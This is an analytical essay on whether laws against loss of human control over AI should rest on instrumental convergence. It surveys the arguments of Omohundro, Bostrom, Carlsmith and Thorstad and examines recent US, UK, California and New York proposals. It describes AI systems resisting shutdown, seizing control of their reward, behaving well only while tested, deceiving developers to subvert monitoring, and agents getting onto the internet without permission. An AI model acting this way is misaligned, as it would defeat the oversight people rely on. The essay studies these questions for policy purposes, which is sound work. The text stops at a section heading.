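# Whether AI regulation aimed at preventing loss of human control should rest on the claim that AI systems will seek power

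## What instrumental convergence claims, and how it leads to a prediction of catastrophe

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain means, such as survival, resources and power, help achieve a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will pursue those means whatever their final goals are. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. Computer scientists and philosophers developed the thesis to predict how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would behave, and it has become one of the main grounds for fearing that AI systems will take control of the future away from humanity. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, treats the problem of power-seeking as one of two influential arguments.

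Many proposals to regulate advanced AI respond to the fear that humans will lose control of it. Whether these proposals should rest on instrumental convergence depends a good deal on which version of the thesis they use, because writers have given that name to claims of very different strength.

### The chess robot and the off switch

The idea comes from the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in a 2008 conference volume), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, keep themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

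Omohundro's plainest illustration, from a March 2008 talk he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess games. Once somebody switches it off, it can play no more of them. Any action that lets somebody reach the switch therefore scores very badly against its goal, and a robot capable enough to recognize this will act to prevent it, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. The robot also has a reason to acquire resources, because more computing time and energy make for better chess, and its goal gives no weight to the harm done to whoever had them before. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew follows this reasoning easily, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up red-faced to shout at him about it.

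The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that there are several instrumental values whose "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. The five he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He preferred not to call these values drives because the word suggests an inner urge. His example is filing a tax return, which serves many human goals by averting trouble even though nobody has a drive to do it.

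Bostrom's own examples are deliberately silly goals, such as calculating the digits of pi or making paperclips. Even an agent with a limited goal may keep using resources after reaching it. An agent whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then check the count again and again, as long as checking doesn't set back any other goal it has.

He also attached qualifications that later summaries tend to omit. Gathering more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do so or whose rivals are as strong as it is. An agent might deliberately change its own final goals, for instance to become a partner others can trust. Knowing that an agent has a reason to gain resources is not enough to predict how it will try to get them. His most dramatic predictions, about expansion across the universe, concern a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human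 ability in almost every domain) with no serious rival.

Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the word "power" plays little part in either man's paper. Later writers grouped most of the items on the lists under that word, because survival, resources and knowledge all enable an agent to achieve more. Power-seeking in this sense means acting to gain or keep the ability to influence outcomes, which includes both saving money and hacking into a data center.

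### Three claims of different strength

Bostrom's formulation has an inference inside it, from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. The philosopher David Thorstad pulled the two apart and then added a claim that goes further than either. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what can be called the usefulness claim, the pursuit claim and the strong thesis:

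- The usefulness claim is that power would help achieve most goals. Thorstad's name for it is "Goal Realization".
- The pursuit claim is that many intelligent agents will in fact pursue power ("Goal Pursuit").
- The strong thesis is that many intelligent agents will pursue power to such a degree that their success would permanently disempower humanity ("Catastrophic Goal Pursuit").

Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, so the usefulness claim holds for money in his case. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he has other goals, including fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare, that he won't give up for money.

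Establishing the usefulness claim only requires asking what would advance various goals. A defender of the pursuit claim also has to know something about what else an agent values and how it chooses, because an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the rest to one. Thorstad mentions, but sets aside, a further assumption that AI systems will behave like agents with goals they try to maximize.

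Even the pursuit claim leaves open how much power an agent will seek. Thorstad pursues money in the mild sense that he wants his salary every month, as nearly everybody does. Far fewer people seek great power at serious harm to others, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail. The strong thesis requires agents that are willing to disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

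In some arguments for catastrophe, the claim that an AI will attempt a takeover rests directly on the claim that a takeover would be useful for its goals. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung reasons that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of goals that humans would not want an AI to have, and that an AI with such goals will therefore try to do it. The dispute over instrumental convergence is largely about whether that conclusion follows.

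### Carlsmith's six premises

The most careful version of the full argument is Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. Carlsmith sets out six premises about the world by 2070, each of which takes the earlier ones as given, and assigns each a rough probability. The short labels for the premises are Thorstad's.

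1. Possibility: developers will be able, at a bearable cost, to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, with a fairly accurate grasp of what power over people would do for those plans.
2. Incentives: there will be strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
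3. Alignment difficulty (leans on instrumental convergence): it will be much harder to build systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would, yet still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking (leans on instrumental convergence): some deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects. Carlsmith's yardstick is more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
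5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Some critics dispute other parts of the argument. They doubt that anybody will build powerful enough machines by 2070, or, in the case of some philosophers, deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Instrumental convergence is used to support the two marked premises. As Thorstad reads the literature, proponents defend the power-seeking premise by arguing that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. They defend alignment difficulty by arguing that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. He adds that the steps to disempowerment and catastrophe require the strong thesis, because a mild tendency to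 seek power would not lead to either.

Both premises also depend on the idea of misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it has goals or behavior that its developers or users did not intend and would not want. Some writers define misalignment by an agent's goals, while Carlsmith defines it by behavior and counts only unintended behavior that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. On his definition, a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock is incompetent but not misaligned, because it was trying to do the right thing. Misaligned behavior is more like an employee stealing from the company than giving a bad presentation.

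Misalignment alone doesn't threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid which, in certain storms, sends power to one town and neglects another. People could suffer badly, but the system doesn't hack into extra computers to improve its plan or resist the engineers who come to take it off the grid. His version of instrumental convergence links misalignment to power-seeking. He claims that if a capable, strategically aware system plans in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should expect it, in general and by default, to sometimes seek power in unintended ways. He presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce systems that never consider power-grabbing plans, though he suspects that would be a "delicate dance".

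Carlsmith also considers why most humans don't seem very hungry for power. He attributes much of their restraint to circumstances. People live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws and social pressure, and many forms of power-seeking would break moral rules they hold dear. Most would gain little by trying to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Comparing this with Thorstad's bank example shows fairly precisely where the two disagree. Both accept that values and circumstances restrain people, but they differ over how much restraint would remain in an artificial agent that could gain power easily.

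### Why intelligence is no guarantee of good goals

Bostrom also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, so a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily have good goals. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent might be superb at all of these and care about nothing except pi. He argues that even if some moral truths would motivate every fully rational being, a system could be extremely good at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

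Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't make bad goals likely. Bostrom allows that with deliberate effort people might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, though he thinks a simpler goal would probably be easier to build in.

Tarsney explains how a tendency to seek power could lead to catastrophe. Suppose agents with most possible final goals have this tendency by default. Developers could train it out, but if intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it, and good goals are hard to instill, they cannot be very confident before release that they have succeeded. The argument also needs a reason to think that a superhuman agent that values power would be catastrophic, and Tarsney offers several candidates. Humanity's loss of power might itself be a catastrophe. The agent might use its power for a final goal that is terrible for people, such as turning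 the solar system into paperclips. Or its best route to power might involve killing or enslaving anyone who could later threaten it.

### What humanity would lose

"Disempowerment" is as ambiguous a word as "power". *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) begins by distinguishing power over people from the power to do things. One person can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth and can do more with it, but the patients gain too. Instrumental convergence is basically a claim about the power to do things, so it doesn't directly follow that humans lose power when AI systems gain it. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that the systems would use up resources people need, or would control people to stop them from interfering.

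Bales then distinguishes three things people might mean by human disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over humans. A basketball coach who drills a team with its consent, and for its good, has power over the players but doesn't dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build decent lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilization.

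These can occur separately, and some versions seem much milder than others. An AI system could direct human labor by paying wages, much as employers do now, and leave daily life largely intact. Bales also imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources and flourishing there while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would then have no say in most of what happens, and he leaves somewhat open whether that counts as disempowerment. The radical forms, in which people lose nearly everything, require much stronger assumptions, namely that AI systems are far more capable than humans and have goals that span vast scales of space and time and are never satisfied.

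In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered if they have lost their influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic means of getting it back, even if they are numerous and prosperous. An AI system taking over a job that people used to do is not enough. Permanent disempowerment in this sense is close to an irreversible form of Bales's disenfranchisement, and it is the sense that matters most for rules against losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise connects Bales's categories with the policy phrase "loss of control", though Bales does not frame them that way.

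Thorstad notes that concern about existential risk from AI has already prompted an international summit and a California bill, and he holds that concern on this scale "should be grounded by a correspondingly strong argument". The strong thesis is about a wide range of intelligent agents, while Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power. A legislator may also have reason to guard against an outcome that nobody has shown to be likely. This leaves open whether supporters of a rule meant to prevent AI from disempowering humanity must first establish the strong thesis.

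## Proposals to ban or halt advanced AI, and how they use the claim

Instrumental convergence can appear in the reasons supporters give for a proposed law, as when a senator warns that machines smarter than people could escape human control, or in the law's definition of what it forbids. If a statute outlawed AI systems that tend to seek power, prosecutors would have to show that a particular system had that tendency. Under a ban on training runs above a certain size, they would have to show only the size, even if every legislator who supported the ban did so because they feared power-seeking machines.

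A law may still be easy to apply, and there may be other good reasons for having it, even if its supporters reasoned badly. But if its definition includes a disputed theory, the law may be impossible to enforce even if the theory is true, because nobody can prove in court that a given machine fits the definition.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

The proposal that relies most on the claim comes from Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024). In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, they argue that governments should forbid developers to build a certain kind of AI. Yoshua Bengio and his co-author Stuart Russell are among the best-known computer scientists in the field, and their co-authors Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield are legal scholars.

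The argument begins with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that increase them. Suppose an agent's objective is to maximize its total reward over a long period, and people control the reward. They may at some point withhold some of it because they dislike what the agent is doing. An agent that plans well enough will find that it could collect more by taking control of the reward away from people and gathering enough resources to keep them from regaining it.

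How far ahead an agent plans matters a great deal here. Suppose, for example, that an agent can receive between 0 and 1 units of reward a day, and the people in charge give it 0.9 on average. If it seized control of its rewards, it would receive nothing for 30 days and could then give itself 1 unit every day. An agent that plans 100 days ahead expects 90 units if it cooperates and 70 if it rebels, so it cooperates. An agent that plans 1,000 days ahead expects 900 units if it cooperates and 970 if it rebels. But if a failed attempt would leave this second agent with nothing, it should still cooperate unless it thinks its chance of success is above about 93 percent (900 divided by 970).

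These numbers also help explain why Cohen and colleagues distrust testing. As long as its chances are below 93 percent, the long-range agent behaves just as a loyal one would. To see the difference, an evaluator has to give it either a real opportunity to take control, which everybody hopes to prevent, or a fake one, say in a sealed-off computer network, which works only if the agent doesn't notice the fake. An agent with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes or suspects a test, has a strong reason to behave well until the test is over. Researchers have since measured this awareness in commercial models. Safe and dangerous agents should therefore both be expected to produce good test results. The argument only covers agents capable enough to see through a test, and a weaker agent may well reveal what it would do.

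Cohen and colleagues extend the reasoning from reward to long-term goals in general. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to better serve a given goal over a long time. They think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, so they would not let developers gain permission to build a sufficiently capable agent of this kind by passing tests. They would also have governments strictly control the resources needed to build one.

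Under that definition, an agent is designed to pick whichever plan best serves its goal, so it cares about nothing else. Thorstad's objection to the usual argument, that an agent may also care about things other than the goal that power would serve, therefore doesn't apply to it. For such agents, the pursuit claim follows fairly directly from the usefulness claim, provided that a good opportunity comes along. And since the surest way to protect a stream of reward is to leave nobody able to interfere with it, Cohen and colleagues reach the strong thesis for this class of agents without needing it to hold for intelligent agents in general.

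It is unclear whether the systems that companies build are long-term planning agents. A language model that has only learned to predict human text isn't one. A model that has also learned long tasks by reinforcement might be, depending on whether training has made it an agent that aims at reward or has only left it with habits that happened to earn reward. These can look much the same from the outside. The claim that such agents will seek power both justifies the law and sets its scope, because the feature that makes them dangerous in theory also determines what the law forbids. If the theory is wrong, there is little reason to single them out. Even if it is right, an enforcement agency has to decide which systems are long-term planners, and a developer can always insist that its product isn't one. Controls on resources partly avoid this problem, because officials can count chips without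 determining what goes on inside a model.

### A treaty that limits the scale of training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, went much further when they drafted an international agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train an AI model using more than 10^24 operations, the basic steps of arithmetic used to measure how much computing goes into a model. Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would be allowed under supervision. Because neither government would trust the other to comply, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. The parties would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI applications.

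The drafters cite several dangers as reasons for the treaty, including geopolitical instability, misuse by malicious people, and human extinction caused by misaligned superintelligence. Only the last involves a machine that acts against human wishes. Someone who expected superintelligent machines to obey orders perfectly might still want the treaty because they worried about who would give the orders.

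MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that the institute's research scientists believe that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe". They expect such a system to pursue goals that nobody intended, and to be lethal as a result. This is the strong thesis, or something very near it, held as a firm forecast. Yet an inspector could properly enforce the main limit in the institute's draft treaty while believing the whole theory was nonsense.

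The rule is clear but crude, because the number of operations is a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be and not to what it will try to do. Better training methods could also produce a more dangerous model below the limit, which is why the draft includes restrictions on research. These restrictions bring back some of the judgment that the numerical limit avoided, since officials would have to decide which lines of work lead toward superintelligence. But they could decide that by considering what makes AI systems more capable, without taking a view on whether capable systems seek power.

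### A prohibition until scientists agree

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the short Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban should last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it, according to the text quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US bill against building new data centers.

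The same summary quotes a 2023 open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop quickly. It raised loss of control as a question, asking whether we should risk it. The 2025 statement sets no time limit and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

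Neither text asserts any version of instrumental convergence. The preamble to the 2025 statement lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and possible extinction, and a person could sign because of any one of them. A critic such as Thorstad could hold that nobody has established the strong thesis and still agree that there is no scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe, since both are true when experts disagree.

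That makes the statement easy to sign, but it leaves out why superintelligence should be treated differently from a new spreadsheet program, which a company can release without a scientific consensus. Putting the burden of proof on developers of superintelligence requires some initial reason for suspicion, and instrumental convergence is an obvious candidate. The strong thesis isn't required, though. A believable account of how control might fail could be enough, and so could the fact that nobody has ever controlled anything far more intelligent than humans.

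The statement would need much more detail to work as law. The signatories use "superintelligence" to mean AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to the word's ordinary meaning. They don't explain how an official would recognize a project heading toward it, or who would decide that a consensus existed. Legislators in two countries have since had to deal with the problem of recognizing such projects.

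### The British bill

In September 2026, members of the UK Parliament proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a supporter who told colleagues that such an AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". He argued that it could seize control of critical infrastructure and run influence operations, so a country that wanted to be sovereign couldn't allow anyone to develop it. ControlAI, which campaigns for such bans, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar laws.

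This is a national security argument, and it differs from the one in *Science*. The speaker asserted that a superintelligence would be able to seize control and that nobody would command it, but he didn't explain why it would try to. Governments often reason this way about armed forces. No state would let a foreign army set up a base in its capital just because the army seemed friendly, and it would refuse without first demanding proof that armies in general tend to attack their hosts.

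Even so, the speech gets some of its force from the pursuit claim, though it stops short of making it. Governments fear an army partly because its commanders have known interests, and the word "rogue" suggests that the AI would have purposes of its own. To describe the AI as "under no one's command" is also to predict that developers will fail to control what they build. If they succeeded, someone would command the AI, and the argument would then be about whoever that was.

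### The American bill

The most detailed of these proposals is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the US Senate. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced it on September 3, 2026 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they introduced it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence.

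The Sanders proposal would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most areas of cognitive work, or at most cognitive tasks. The definition also covers a system that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment and carry out the plan. The first part is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence because it includes a system that is slightly better than people at slightly more than half of cognitive tasks.

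An earlier version of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* was broader still. According to a summary released with the announcement, it would have covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals human reasoning. Under the September 3 wording, Brockman would have come close to admitting that the bill covered Astra.

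The rest of the bill deals with systems short of superintelligence. It would immediately halt work on advanced AI, meaning models trained with 10^25 operations or more. That threshold is ten times the limit in the draft treaty, though by outside estimates GPT-4 had already passed the bill's threshold in 2023. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that firms would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

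Individuals who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves the firm.

Finally, the bill bans "precursor" systems. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the bill's definition of a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill then lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and using it only inside the company counts as deployment. The first is the capacity to automate AI research and development or greatly speed it up. The list also includes the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical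 or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

All of these are capability triggers, meaning legal conditions that depend on what a system is able to do. A conduct trigger would depend on what people have observed the system doing. The disempowerment clause is also a capability trigger, because it would cover a system that could disempower humanity even if the system never tried to and showed no inclination to. The definition therefore doesn't rely on any version of instrumental convergence, and a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove anything about what the system wanted.

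Still, the list makes most sense to someone who has read the arguments for catastrophe, because hacking, deception and self-modification are the means by which a power-seeking AI might escape human control. The exception is help with weapons design. It doesn't bring anyone closer to an AI that outthinks humans, so it is a precursor only to the second kind of superintelligence, the kind that can destroy humanity, and a person might well be the one who causes that destruction.

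### What the American sponsors and supporters assert

The sponsors say little about what AI systems will want. Sanders asked in an interview whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). The word "could" makes this a claim about possibility, which is even weaker than the pursuit claim.

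Most of their case is about companies and what has already gone wrong. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points to executives who publicly admit that they don't fully understand their technology and that it is escaping their control. It cites recent incidents, including one that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet without permission. It also raises misuse, saying that people have used AI to create new viruses.

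Meta and OpenAI both promised to stop development if their systems went beyond what they could operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise, so Congress should hold them to it. The same argument could be made about a chemical plant, so it doesn't depend on the claim that AI systems will seek power. Casar made a similar comparison when he told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each firm's own tolerance for risk.

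Employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill gave different reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thinks the most likely outcome on the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". His forecast is as bleak as the strong thesis would support, but he didn't say what would cause the catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He objects to the gamble itself, and his objection would hold even if a good outcome were more likely.

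One of these supporters expects catastrophe, another thinks the odds are unacceptable whatever their exact value, and the two sponsors mostly want to regulate an industry they believe has lost control. They didn't need to persuade one another about how intelligent agents in general behave before backing the same text.

### Whether the American bill would outlaw AI already in use

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that on a plain reading it bans today's leading systems. He relies on a press release for the bill, in which its sponsors said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors.

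He grants that the second is arguable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers a capacity to "automate" research, and "greatly" doesn't apply to that.

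The other traits raise similar problems. A chatbot that can write a convincing letter from a fictional bank has the capacity to deceive humans in some sense, and so does a program that bluffs well at poker. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but people deciding whether to risk 20 years in prison would have to guess how. Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law generally means going ahead despite a known serious risk, and an engineer who has read the sponsors' press release would have difficulty denying knowledge of the risk.

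Casar has told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. He is right about the pause, which applies only above 10^25 operations, but this doesn't answer the point about precursors, because the ban on those depends on a system's traits and not its size. What the sponsors said on September 3 offers a better answer. Casar complained then that AI models had become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and wanted Congress to ban such systems immediately. If that is the aim, a law that catches the strongest current models is working as intended. But legislators ought to know that they would be voting to ban a good deal of existing AI, even though the bill is presented as a ban on superintelligence.

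Banning something for what it could do isn't unusual. Private citizens can't legally own nuclear weapons, even if they never use them, and the sponsors' comparison of the penalties suggests that they have this model in mind. The comparison works best for the weapons trait, which is plainly dangerous whatever the machine's motives. Applying it to the capacity to speed up AI research also requires arguing that faster research leads to superintelligence and that superintelligence leads to disaster. Many supporters rely on some version of instrumental convergence to argue the second point.

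Others object to the bill's timing or scale. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". President Trump told the United Nations that same week that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. The Associated Press considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

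### Defining a ban by the outcome people fear

Lawyers who debate these proposals have raised a different difficulty. Campaigners often describe the ban they want as a ban on systems that could cause human extinction. This tells the public what is at stake, but it gives a court almost no basis for deciding which systems are banned. Nobody can test whether a system could cause extinction, and conclusive evidence would exist only after the extinction, when there would be no court to hear it. A developer may sincerely believe that its system could do no such thing, and experts would testify on both sides.

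The disempowerment clause in the American bill has this problem, and the word "disempowerment" adds another because, as Bales's distinctions show, it can refer to several different losses, some much milder than others. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary mentioned "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one way to disempower humanity. That is more concrete, but "undermining" a government could cover a great deal, and a capable hacking tool under human control might do it.

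The lawyers' remedy is to define a ban by operational proxies, which are things that accompany the danger and that an inspector can check in advance. One reply from the other side is that this confuses a slogan with a statute. People may campaign against a feared outcome and leave drafters to find the proxies, as happened with the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons. That law identified the forbidden guns by make and model, including copies, or by lists of features that differed somewhat by type of weapon, so nobody had to prove that a particular rifle would be used in a massacre.

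The precursor list is an attempt to do the same for AI, but such a list is hard to write. "Could cause extinction" is too vague to enforce, while "can deceive humans" is so broad that it may cover half the industry. A threshold based on the number of operations is precise but a poor guide to danger. The gun law had a similar problem, as manufacturers went on selling very similar rifles without the listed features. People also agree less about which features matter in AI, because nobody has yet seen the outcome the law is meant to prevent. The drafters have to base their list on a theory of how it would happen.

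Casar seems to have moved toward a narrower proxy. In early November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. He said on the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. When the interviewers asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill. Schlangen notes that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears in that bill once, without a definition. The drafters of a skinny bill would need a definition that separates an AI system that improves its successors from the ordinary use of AI to write code at an AI company, but they wouldn't have to settle whether either system would seek power.

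## Laws that require testing, incident reports and the means to shut systems down

Existing laws on the most advanced AI models mostly leave companies free to build them. California, New York and the European Union require the largest developers to look for certain dangers, set out how they will deal with them, and report serious incidents to officials. Members of Congress have proposed adding mandatory federal testing, a power to order a model shut down, and public research into whether AI systems form goals of their own.

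Every duty in these texts depends on a fact about a model or its developer. A capability trigger, based on what a model can do, might require extra safeguards for any model that can give expert help with making a nerve agent, even if nobody has ever asked it about nerve agents. Under a conduct trigger, based on what a model has been observed doing, a developer might have to file a report if logs show that a model switched off a monitoring program, even if the model isn't especially capable. Legislators also use size, such as the number of operations in training or the company's revenue, mostly to decide which firms have to comply.

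Neither trigger seems to require an opinion about instrumental convergence. An examiner can test what a model is able to do and check a log for what it did. But drafters have described some kinds of conduct in terms that are hard to apply without judging what the model was trying to do.

### California and New York

The state senate agreed to the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) by 29 votes to 8, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill, and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

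These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do when a model reaches one. These thresholds are capability triggers, but each company sets its own. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a company fails to follow its published framework.

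Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows such thresholds in use. The company judged that the model had crossed one threshold because it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged that the model had not crossed the next, which is about replacing the rare experts needed to make new weapons. These judgments are less firm than they appear. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the successor model's biological tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agreed with Anthropic that the successor hadn't crossed the higher threshold, but complained that nobody knew what score would have counted as crossing it.

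In its findings, the legislature lists "loss of control", along with hacking and biological attacks, as a possible result of "malicious uses and malfunctions", and a machine can malfunction without wanting anything. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model's "evading the control" of its developer or user. The phrase sounds deliberate but need not imply intent, since biologists say that a virus evades the immune system without meaning that it has a plan.

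A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require actual harm. The exception is a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring." This counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior.

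The words "to subvert" could describe a purpose or just an effect. If they describe a purpose, the attorney general would need evidence that the model was trying to get around its controls, whereas if they describe an effect, showing that the deception worked against those controls would be enough. Conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it raises a similar question. Theft normally requires an intention to take what belongs to somebody else, so a court would have to decide what intention to attribute to the hypothetical human.

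Even the more demanding reading requires far less than the pursuit claim. A lawyer would argue about the immediate aim of one model on one occasion, much as lawyers argue about what a driver was trying to do at a junction, and would not have to show that intelligent agents in general pursue power.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations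 (RAISE Act)*, the amendment replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions.

New York's amended list of critical safety incidents closely follows California's, including deception of the developer and loss of control that causes death or injury. New York sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model; none of these items covers why the model acted as it did.

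### The European code

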